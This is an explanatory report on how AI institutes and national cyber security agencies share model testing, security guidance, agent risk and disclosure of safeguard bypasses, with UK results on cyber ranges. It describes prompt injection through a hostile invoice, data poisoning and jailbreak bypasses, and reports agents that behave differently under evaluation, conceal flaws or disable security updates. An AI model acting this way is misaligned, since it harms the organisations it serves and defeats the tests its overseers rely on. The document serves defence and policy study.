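# How AI institutes work with national cyber security agencies

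## The two kinds of agency and where their work meets

AI institutes are government bodies that measure the abilities and risks of advanced AI models. Cyber security agencies, also government bodies, protect national networks, publish security advice and help handle attacks. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first AI institutes in November 2023, and other countries followed. All these countries already had cyber security agencies. The work of the two now overlaps because AI models have become good at hacking. The ITPro article *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* recounts that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

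The institutes mostly test frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model works as an agent when software lets it use tools over many steps, running a command, reading the output and then choosing what to try next. An agent can therefore attempt a break-in that a chatbot could only explain.

### An ordinary task for each

An AI institute's main work is capability evaluation, which means testing what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models on hacking tasks that range from easy to expert level. Its *Our Research Agenda* reports more than 80 automated cyber evaluations, which cover finding software flaws, reconnaissance and writing attack tools. Automated tests are quick but often miss the full extent of what a model can do in skilled hands, so specialists in hacking and in AI then work with the model themselves. The institute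 calls this expert probing and uses it partly to measure how little human help an agent needs to finish a task. The institute also planned tests on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where an agent has to chain many steps together as a real intruder would.

In pre-deployment testing, the institute does all this before the public gets the model. The developer often has to supply a special version, because released models carry safeguards. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from DSIT, then the UK science department, describes these as "the protections in place to make sure AI behaves as intended". A safeguard may make a model refuse to write malware, and the tester can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have written it. Developers therefore frequently provide models with weakened safeguards or none, as CAISI, the US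 institute's name at the time, announced in May 2026. Testers separately try to get round the safeguards on the version meant for release.

The institutes study more than hacking. The first test that the US institute developed with the company Scale AI consists of 600 chemistry questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). UK AISI also studies crime, persuasion and AI systems that escape human control.

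Cyber security agencies routinely tell organisations that an intruder may be inside their networks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does this through a service called Early Warning, which notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises in the year to 31 August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The NCSC also received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks that year. The victim needed its support in 337 cases, 80 of which it counted as nationally significant.

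These agencies also act as intermediaries between the people who find software flaws and the firms that have to fix them. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay, because publishing earlier would show attackers how to exploit the flaw. Japan's IPA, a public body with cyber security duties, publishes quarterly figures on the flaw reports it receives.

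### Three separate problems

"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from attack, judging how far AI helps attackers, or using AI for defence. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) sorts incidents similarly, by AI's role. The AI may be the target, but attackers may also use it to deceive people with more convincing phishing messages, and defenders may use it as a decoy to deceive intruders.

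Protecting AI systems looked most like the work that cyber security agencies already did. A model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are files on a server, and a thief can copy them. CISA, the US civilian cyber agency, treated an AI incident much like any other attack in 2024, when it and a group of companies spent four hours on a simulated attack involving an AI-enabled system. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* lists what they looked for, such as opportunities to share information. But some attacks only work because the target is a model. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read and follow, or slip bad examples into training data, and an ordinary software patch does not fix either problem. Defending against those attacks requires people who have trained models, and UK AISI had hired such people from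 AI companies and universities.

Judging how much AI helps attackers needed both kinds of agency from the outset. UK AISI first draws up scenarios of serious harm with the NCSC and other security partners, then works out what a model would have to be able to do in each one and builds tests for those abilities. Without the scenarios, it could end up testing models on puzzles that no real attacker faces. Threat intelligence also helps show which models are worth testing. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC has seen Russian hackers adapt and retrain open models. Anyone can download these models, and the safeguards on a company's own chatbot service don't prevent this kind of use.

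Test results and incident records can seem to disagree. In 2025 UK AISI saw a model complete an expert-level cyber task for the first time. *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a summary of the NCSC's annual review by the trade body techUK, reports that the NCSC observed no use of AI that enabled a new class of attack in the real attacks it handled over the following year. These findings can both be true, because a test measures what a model can do when specialists operate it, whereas incident records cover what attackers have already done, and only where investigators can tell that AI was involved. The incident data are a good reason not to read a test score as a forecast of next month's attacks. The score still matters, because a new ability appears in the records only after it has harmed someone.

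Using AI for defence requires permission to search other people's systems and a way to get the fixes installed, and an institute's testing work provides neither. The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran internal hackathons in which frontier AI found more than 400 software flaws in public-sector IT, all of which have since been patched, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. An institute can help by sharing what it knows about getting good work out of a model. UK AISI also studies ways to give defenders access to strong models on better terms than attackers get.

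In principle, one body could do all of this. A cyber security agency can hire machine-learning researchers, and people do move between the two fields. UK AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, according to the institute. But the institutes had the agreements with developers, and governments would have wanted somebody to test models for chemistry and biology anyway. An institute would be worse off than an agency if it had to work alone. UK AISI says its research has an effect mainly through policymakers, international standards and AI developers. Those routes don't include organisations such as water companies, which call the NCSC when they have an intruder in their network.

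### Names, parents and powers

The UK government founded its institute as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 (GovInsider, *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*). UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office under the *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026, when the prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Older documents place it in DSIT.

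The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name followed an executive order of 29 September. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The center has stayed in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, but in practice its line of command has become less clear. In an Associated Press story published as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The same story gives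 CAISSI's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's.

Japan founded the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024. According to J-AISI (2026), its secretariat is inside the Innovation Platform Agency (IPA), which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, and a council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety. The IPA's English name was Information-technology Promotion Agency until 2026. The agency has cyber security duties, but Japan's coordinating body for cyber security is the National Cybersecurity Office in the Cabinet Secretariat, which also takes part in J-AISI.

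| Body | Kind | Parent | Can it compel anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | AI institute | Cabinet Office | No: voluntary agreements with developers |
| NCSC | Cyber security agency | GCHQ | No: it advises, and sector regulators enforce |
| CAISSI | AI institute | NIST, Commerce Department | No: voluntary agreements with developers |
| CISA | Cyber security agency | Department of Homeland Security | Yes, civilian federal agencies, through binding directives |
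| National Security Agency (NSA) | Signals intelligence agency that also gives cyber security advice | Department of Defense | Yes, the operators of the government's national security systems |
| J-AISI | AI institute | Secretariat in the IPA | No: it publishes guides and supports others |
| IPA | Public body with cyber security duties | Economy ministry and Digital Agency | No general power over companies |
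| National Cybersecurity Office | Coordinating body for cyber security | Cabinet Secretariat | It coordinates ministries, which regulate companies |

So no institute here can order a developer to hand over a model. In the US this was deliberate. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying about AI models in 2025, "we're not going to regulate it". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the institute into law, which Congress had not yet done.

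### One invented release, from access to incident

Suppose that a company has finished a frontier model, Heron, and means to release it in six weeks. It gives the AI institute early access under a voluntary agreement, and includes a version without safeguards. The cyber security agency has no such agreement and sees Heron only through the institute. (The United States has moved away from this pattern since an executive order of June 2026 gave the NSA a part in testing.)

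This kind of access can stop. In September 2026, UK AISI published a letter saying that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Press reports that month said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was over. By 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. During any such gap, a cyber security agency that relies on the institute for information about new models loses that information too.

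Heron gets through most of the institute's automated tasks and then takes over a simulated company network on the cyber range. The institute's staff can describe exactly what the model did, but they are less able to judge how serious it is because they do not work in real networks every day. Colleagues from the cyber security agency point out that a well-run bank would have noticed the intrusion early. They also recognise the weakness Heron used, because they keep finding it in water companies.

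During the same tests, Heron finds an unknown flaw in a widely used file-transfer program. Heron's developer needs to be told what Heron can do and where its safeguards failed, and the institute already talks to the developer. The organisations that run the program need to be told to tighten their defences, in a warning that does not reveal the flaw, and the cyber security agency has their contact details. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) classes such exchanges as information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions. It distinguishes this from incident reporting, which is formal notification to a designated government body.

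Under the rules of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the cyber security agency privately tells the program's maker about the flaw and agrees a delay before disclosure. Heron's release date limits that delay, since anyone with access to the model might then find the same flaw. The agency will only know the date if the institute or the developer shares it. Narayan claims that a central monitoring service has helped to cut the time the UK government takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Repairs that began on the day of the discovery would still be unfinished at Heron's release if they took 50 days, but would finish about a month before it if they took eight, provided that the program's maker had a patch ready.

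Three months after the release, an agent running on Heron breaks into a water company. The cyber security agency knows how to contain an intrusion and save the evidence, but it does not know whether a criminal directed the agent or the agent strayed from a harmless task. It may be able to find out from the developer's logs, and the institute may have seen similar behaviour in its tests.

Governments were still working out how to handle such a case in late 2026. In the United States, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) explains that the government's AI Action Plan tells NIST and its AI institute to work with industry so that incident response standards cover AI. In the UK, Narayan announced on 12 October that the NCSC, UK AISI and the culture and digital department would jointly develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. Ministers were also considering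 a duty to report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that this duty might fall only on operators of essential services. The water company would then have to report the break-in, but Heron's developer, which holds the logs, would not.

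## Joint guidance on securing AI systems, from 2023 to 2026

Cyber security agencies began publishing joint advice on AI at about the time the first AI institutes were founded. On 27 November 2023, a few weeks after the UK's AI Safety Summit, the NCSC and CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with partners in 16 other countries. Later documents covered narrower subjects, such as running a model that another company built, and in May 2026 the agencies published guidance on AI agents. None of this guidance is legally binding.

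### Four stages of building a system

The NCSC led the work on the Guidelines and, in *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, called them the first of their kind to be agreed globally. The document lists 21 partners besides the NCSC and CISA. Two are American, the NSA and the FBI. Australia, Canada, Chile, Czechia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Norway and Singapore are each represented by a national cyber security agency or response team. Estonia is represented by its Information System Authority and its National Cyber Security Centre; Japan by its cyber security centre (NISC) and the Cabinet Office's science and technology secretariat; and Poland by its digital ministry and the research institute NASK. The other two partners are Nigeria's IT development agency and South Korea's National Intelligence Service. Seventeen companies and research bodies contributed,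 including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

The NCSC wrote the Guidelines mainly for providers, meaning organisations that develop an AI system and offer it under their own name. Many of them build on a model that another company trained. The Guidelines put most of the burden on providers because their customers can rarely judge the risks. A hospital that buys an AI triage tool has no good way to inspect the model inside it, so the provider should take responsibility for how secure the tool is when the hospital uses it. Where the provider can't remove a risk, it should tell the hospital and explain how to use the tool safely.

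In the design stage, the provider asks whether the task needs AI. It then works out who might attack the system, and what would happen if an attacker took over a component or the component behaved unexpectedly. It restricts the actions that the AI can trigger, such as changing files. It also isolates and scans any model it downloads, because a model file can carry code that runs when someone loads it.

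Development covers suppliers and record-keeping. The provider keeps track of its models, data, prompts and logs, and records where the training data came from and how the system might fail. The NCSC also warns about technical debt, the shortcuts that save engineers time now but create more work later. It expects AI teams to have a lot of it because they work quickly in a field with few settled methods.

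At the deployment stage, the provider has to guard both the model's files and its query interface, because an attacker can steal the weights or reconstruct the model from the running system's answers to many queries. The provider releases the system only after security testing, makes the safest settings the default, and trains its staff to handle AI incidents.

Once the system is running, the provider monitors its inputs and outputs. It treats a major update as a new version, since changing the model, the data or the prompts can affect how the whole system behaves. It also allows outside researchers to look for flaws and report them.

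Much of the advice in the Guidelines is ordinary software security, aligned with NIST's existing framework for secure software development. The newer part is a short list of attacks on the model itself, such as planting bad training data (data poisoning) and hiding instructions in text the model reads (prompt injection). The Guidelines describe what a careful provider does but set no thresholds to meet. This makes compliance hard to audit, but it also makes the Guidelines easy to agree with, which probably helped 18 countries to sign.

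The guidelines have no legal force of their own. The NCSC supplies the text "as is" and accepts no liability beyond what the law requires. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W of the NCSC promised that the NCSC and CISA would review the text regularly and asked for feedback on how organisations had implemented it.

### Other people's models and other people's data

The NSA led the next two documents through its Artificial Intelligence Security Center. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) expands on the deployment and operation stages for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own servers or in a private cloud. It does not cover firms that only subscribe to a chatbot. CISA, the FBI and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote it with the NSA. In its press release, the NSA (2024) said the document was intended for defence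 companies and the owners of national security systems.

The agencies want the person responsible for an organisation's cyber security to be responsible for its AI systems too. That person's team should get the developer's threat model, a written account of who might attack the system and how. The team should inspect a downloaded model in a separate zone before allowing it onto the main network. It should repeat all accuracy and security tests on each new version, and be able to return to the old version quickly if something goes wrong.

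The agencies' strictest advice is to keep the model's weights in an isolated store that no one person can open alone. This seems excessive for a company running a freely downloadable model, since a thief could download the same file. It makes more sense for a defence company that has trained a model further on secret material, because an attacker who gets the weights may be able to recover some of that material.

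The same bodies, except the Canadian one, published *AI Data Security* (2025). The NSA reasons that a model learns its decision rules from data, so anyone who can change the data can change the rules. The document covers three risks: inaccurate data from a supplier, data poisoned by an attacker, and drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data.

Many of the ten practices the agencies recommend help an organisation prove where its data came from and that nobody has altered it. The organisation logs each dataset's origin in a record that allows additions but no edits. It computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. Whoever revises the data signs the revision. Other practices cover encryption, access, secure deletion and regular risk assessments.

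These methods work well against an intruder who tampers with stored files, but much less well against a dataset that was already poisoned when it arrived, because the signature then only proves that the poisoned version hasn't changed. The agencies accept that nobody can assume data scraped from the web is clean. They suggest asking suppliers to certify formally that their data contains no known compromised material, but a supplier could do so in good faith without knowing that the data is poisoned.

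In its alert *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA "encouraged" defence companies, national security system owners, federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators to review the guide. CISA and the NSA can give orders to some of these groups, but here they only made recommendations.

In January 2025 the UK government moved a little closer to guidance that an outsider could check, when DSIT published the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, a voluntary code of 13 principles, with an implementation guide. The Code is the work of one government, so it has no list of signatories. The NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* gives the scope of this work as all AI systems throughout their life, with a particular focus on the organisations that develop and deploy them. The Code adds a stage to those in the 2023 Guidelines,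 for disposing of models and data at the end of a system's life.

ETSI, a European standards body, then used the Code as the basis for EN 304 223, a standard that sets baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems. The standard is voluntary too, but a buyer can write it into a contract and ask for proof that the supplier meets it. That is much harder to do with guidelines that describe good practice.

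### Five ways for an agent to go wrong

The documents up to 2025 mostly treat an AI system as something that attackers may steal or corrupt. An AI agent could also do damage itself, using permissions that its owner gave it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre addressed this risk in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-authored with CISA, the NSA, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and the UK's NCSC. The NSA (2026) announced that it was joining the Australian centre, which suggests that the Australians led the work. CISA published the guidance on 1 May 2026. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first cyber security guidance on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of these five countries.

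The agencies wrote for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies, whether they build agents or only use them. Their basic rule is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest checking whether the task is necessary. For example, a company could stop producing a report that nobody reads instead of having an agent fill it in.

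The guidance sorts the risks into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Suppose a furniture maker gives an agent access to its accounts inbox and payment system so that it can read suppliers' invoices, check them against orders and pay them.

Privilege risk depends on what the agent has permission to do. To avoid delays, the furniture maker lets it pay any amount to any account. A criminal then sends an invoice containing instructions for the agent. The criminal has no right to move the company's money, but the agent does, so the bank sees an ordinary payment from an authorised user. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, because somebody without privileges gets a trusted program to use its privileges on their behalf. In the agencies' example, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An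 attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

Design and configuration risk comes from how the company set up the system. For example, the software might check the agent's permissions only once, at startup. If the finance manager later withdraws the agent's permission to pay a supplier whose bill is in dispute, the agent will keep paying that supplier until someone restarts it.

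Behaviour risks can arise without an attacker. The furniture maker tells the agent to leave no invoice overdue, and the agent pays the disputed bill to clear it from the list. The agencies' own example is an agent that has to keep a system running and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. They also warn that an agent may behave differently during evaluation or conceal flaws that it finds. Either would weaken the argument that an agent is safe to run because it passed its tests.

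Structural risk arises when agents depend on one another. If an agent that matches invoices to orders invents a match, the agent that makes payments may accept it and send the money. A fault in how agents hand tasks to each other can also make them replan and repeat work until the system runs out of capacity.

The accountability risk is that the company may then struggle to find out what happened. Its log shows a valid payment by an authorised agent. The explanation may be spread across several agents' long, repetitive logs, and running the same request again may produce a different result.

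### Privilege, identity and the unexpected

Much of the agencies' advice amounts to giving an agent as little access as possible. The furniture maker could split the job so that one agent reads the inbox and drafts payments but cannot send money, while a separate component that never reads email makes the payments. A hostile invoice could still lead to a bad draft, but a person or another component would have to act on it before any money was sent.

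Each agent also needs its own identity. If all the company's agents log in with the same secret key, a thief who steals it can pose as any of them, and no one can tell from the logs which one acted. The agencies therefore recommend giving each agent a separate cryptographic key and keeping a registry of approved agents, so that the system can refuse any agent or key not listed there. They prefer credentials that expire when a job is complete over ones that last for years. The system should also check the agent's permissions at every request, which would have stopped Tuesday's payment to the disputed supplier.

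The agencies want a person to approve each action that could do serious harm before an agent takes it. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions these are. At the furniture maker, they might include any change to a supplier's bank details. The agencies also want systems to prevent agents from writing to their own logs, and to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They illustrate the danger with an insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

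The basic rule, read strictly, excludes the furniture maker's agent, because paying suppliers is hardly a low-risk task. Yet the agencies also write at length about approvals for high-impact actions, which would have little use if agents did only harmless work. The two can be reconciled if the agent prepares payments and a person makes them. The company would then lose much of the time it hoped to save, and a clerk who has to approve 200 drafts a day will soon stop reading them. As a partial remedy, the agencies suggest sorting actions by their likely impact and how easily someone could reverse them. The clerk could then check the few important payments properly.

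The agencies conclude that organisations should assume agents "may behave unexpectedly" until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, and should put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. In the 2023 Guidelines, unexpected behaviour was one of the things a provider should consider when modelling threats, but by 2026 the agencies wanted organisations to base their whole plan on it. The furniture maker can't list every mistake its agent might make, but it can cap the day's total payments and hold each one for a few hours so that somebody has time to cancel it. The NCSC's own advice of August 2026 included a means of emergency shutdown, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*.

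The agencies' best argument for this caution, which may look excessive for a technology that companies already use widely, is that existing evaluations of agent security are limited. They can give different results after small changes in wording and capture only part of the conditions in real use. The agencies say that these limits can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". If nobody can establish in advance what an agent will do, limiting the damage it can cause is sensible, at least where that damage would be expensive.

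The guidance argues less convincingly that AI security belongs within established cyber security frameworks. The agencies reason that AI systems run on software, hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT. CISA has made a similar case that red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, belongs within proven methods of software evaluation. The argument is clearly right for keys, logs and permissions. But the agencies concede that rules designed for human staff don't always work for AI agents, and existing frameworks offer little help with an agent that conceals what it has found.

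The legal force of the agent guidance is no greater than that of its predecessors. CISA (2026) urged readers to "read and implement" it, while the Australian text disclaims liability and describes itself as general material that nobody should treat as legal advice. (US guidance on test environments followed in October 2026.)

### Reporting a bypass that has no patch

Safeguard bypasses, the inputs or methods that get a model to give help its developer meant to block, fall within the work of both AI institutes and cyber security agencies. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* (2025) was joint work with the NCSC on this problem. Kate S, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, and Robert Kirk, a research scientist at UK AISI, wrote it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched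 bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting bypasses.

The guidance builds on the NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit*, which the agency wrote for ordinary software. It also draws on UK AISI's experience of evaluating safeguards and judging a competition to attack AI agents, as Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*.

The early steps of software disclosure apply almost unchanged to AI models. A developer needs an email address or web form that reaches the people who can fix the problem, and a clear scope so that researchers know what counts as a bypass. Reports have to be easy to track and reproduce, which takes more care with a model than with most software because the same input can produce different answers. Kirk and Kate S advise developers to review their own safeguards and address the first weaknesses they find before they invite reports from the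 public. They also warn that sorting the reports could take a lot of work, and that a developer without mature security processes may mishandle them.

Developers can't repair an AI model in the way they repair ordinary software. An ordinary flaw usually sits in particular lines of code, so an engineer can rewrite them, confirm that the old attack no longer works and send out an update. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes a machine-learning model, so its flaws are often harder to identify precisely, though they can still be easy to exploit. No single line of code makes the model comply with a request like the one in the report. The developer can train the model further or add a filter for such requests, but a different request may still get through, and a broader filter will start to block requests from honest users.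 The developer also can't force a fix on copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

Severity is also hard to judge. A weakness that hardly matters in a shop's chatbot may be serious in an agent that can make payments, and the person reporting it may not know where the model is in use. The usual definition of a vulnerability, used by the programme that gives software flaws their public reference numbers, is little help because it requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A model may give a criminal dangerous instructions while running normally and leaking no private data.

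The agreed delay before publication also has no obvious end without a patch, because publication may never become harmless. Some attacks transfer from one company's model to another's. If the finder tells only one developer, the others stay exposed, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Kirk and Kate S left mitigation, severity and transfer between models as questions for further research, along with how public these programmes should be.

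Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a bypass once they learn of it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. They also observe that researchers consistently find new bypasses, so such a fix probably closes one route and leaves the general weakness in place. It is still worth making if criminals are using that route.

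*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. It found that only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI, and 36% provided no disclosure channel. The hard questions about severity and delay don't arise yet for that 36%, because researchers have no official way to send them a report.

### Who signs, and who follows

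Cyber security agencies appear to write most of this guidance, and AI institutes seldom sign it, according to the lists of authors and signatories.

| Document | Lead | Authors or signatories | AI institute among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for secure AI system development, November 2023 | NCSC, with CISA | 23 bodies from 18 countries | No |
| Deploying AI Systems Securely, April 2024 | NSA | 7 bodies from 5 countries | No |
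| UK Code of Practice, January 2025 | DSIT | UK government | Not separately, but UK AISI was then part of DSIT |
| AI Data Security, May 2025 | NSA | 6 bodies from 4 countries | No |
| From bugs to bypasses, 2025 | UK AISI and NCSC | 2 bodies from 1 country | Yes |
| Careful adoption of agentic AI services, May 2026 | Australian Cyber Security Centre | 6 bodies from 5 countries | No |

The institutes' absence from the 2023 list of signatories proves little, because the first institutes were only weeks old. By May 2026 the UK and US institutes had been testing models for some time, but they were still not among the signatories. The earlier lists were not limited to cyber security agencies, since the FBI signed three of these documents and a Japanese science secretariat signed the first. Habit may explain the institutes' absence better than a decision to exclude them, because the same few cyber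 security agencies signed one document after another. Institutes can also publish separately, as J-AISI does with its guides. Singapore, whose cyber security agency signed in 2023, also has its own guidelines.

An institute may have influenced guidance it didn't sign. Its staff may have commented on drafts, and the 2026 passages about agents that behave differently under evaluation concern a problem that matters to anyone who tests models. But the 2023 acknowledgements credit 17 outside organisations, none of them an AI institute. The reading list in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's agent guidance includes a risk framework from NIST but nothing from an AI institute. This omission is strange because the guidance calls for better evaluations of agents and recommends that evaluators share their findings.

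There appears to be no published survey of how many organisations follow these documents. When the 2023 Guidelines came out, Halfacree wrote in *CISA, NCSC Publish Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* that none of the major AI companies had said it would adopt them, even though several had contributed to the text. The article does not cover what the companies did later.

The closest thing to a measurement of the Guidelines' effect is a finding by Piao and colleagues on disclosure channels. The Guidelines ask providers to let researchers report flaws, but nearly two years later, more than a third of the vendors in the study had no channel for this. The finding covers only one of dozens of recommendations, and without a comparable figure from before November 2023, it can't show whether the Guidelines changed anything.

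## The United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute tests, the NCSC advises

Guidance on AI security sets out what organisations should do but gives them little idea how soon. In the UK, much of the evidence on urgency comes from UK AISI's tests, which ministers and the NCSC use in public warnings. For example, on 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 15 April two ministers wrote to British business leaders about it.

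### From the test to the warnings

Anthropic gave UK AISI early access to Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the work on the model as pre-deployment testing but doesn't give the date or terms of the access. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model could carry out a multi-stage attack on a vulnerable network without human help, a task that would take professionals days.

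We can infer fairly safely that the institute then briefed ministers. In their letter, *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) cited the Mythos test. Liz Kendall was then the science secretary, with UK AISI in her department, and Dan Jarvis was the security minister. They added that the abilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. UK AISI published its post on doubling times in May and described the faster estimate as an internal one from February, so the ministers seem to have had figures that the institute had not yet published. Their letter doesn't show who briefed them, or whether the NCSC took part.

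The ministers asked companies to discuss cyber risk regularly at board level, get certified under Cyber Essentials (a government-backed scheme that covers basic protections), and follow the NCSC's advice. They wrote that the defences against AI-driven attacks were those the government already recommended against ordinary attacks.

In a letter in the Financial Times at the same time, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, urged organisations to raise their basic level of security, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* summarises a separate piece in which he expected AI to make flaws easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit. He thought the longer-term effect could still be good if software suppliers used the same tools on their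 own products.

A week after the ministers' letter, the communications regulator Ofcom passed the finding on to operators of essential services, but described it differently. The ministers had called Mythos Preview "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model the institute had assessed, while Ofcom called it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. A company that received both letters would have had trouble deciding how worried to be. Both descriptions have some basis in the institute's post, where the institute reported continued improvement on short tasks and significant improvement on long attacks.

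The NCSC gave a more specific warning on 1 May. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent software updates as AI exposed hidden flaws. UK AISI's test probably contributed to this warning, but The Record's account doesn't establish that, and the NCSC has plenty of its own sources. The two bodies were already working on the subject before Anthropic announced the model. UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced a joint post on how defenders could use AI to harden systems, investigate threats and automate their response.

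### Short tasks and a long attack

UK AISI's shorter tests are capture-the-flag tasks. The testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a vulnerable system, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve it. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed tasks at that level 73% of the time.

These tasks test one skill at a time. To test a whole intrusion, the institute built The Last Ones, a cyber range that represents a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

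Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. UK AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version from further along in its development), which finished it in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

It would be easy to conclude that the newer checkpoint was twice as good as the older one, but ten attempts are too few to show that. The Wilson interval is a standard way to find which underlying success rates are reasonably compatible with a result. For *k* successes in *n* attempts, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

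(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, this gives 0.36 ± 0.25, or roughly 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it gives 31% to 83%. A model that succeeds 45% of the time could easily produce either result. Randomly shuffling the nine successes among the twenty attempts would produce a gap of at least three between the two sets about 37% of the time.

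The same caution applies to a later test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The British and American institutes published the result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which also gives the best scores up to that summer.

| Model on The Last Ones | Attempts finished | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
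| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Best result by July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |

The average number of steps completed is better evidence of a real improvement than the three completed attempts, because it reflects the difference between failing at step 30 and failing at step 5. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, averaged 16, although some steps are much harder than others.

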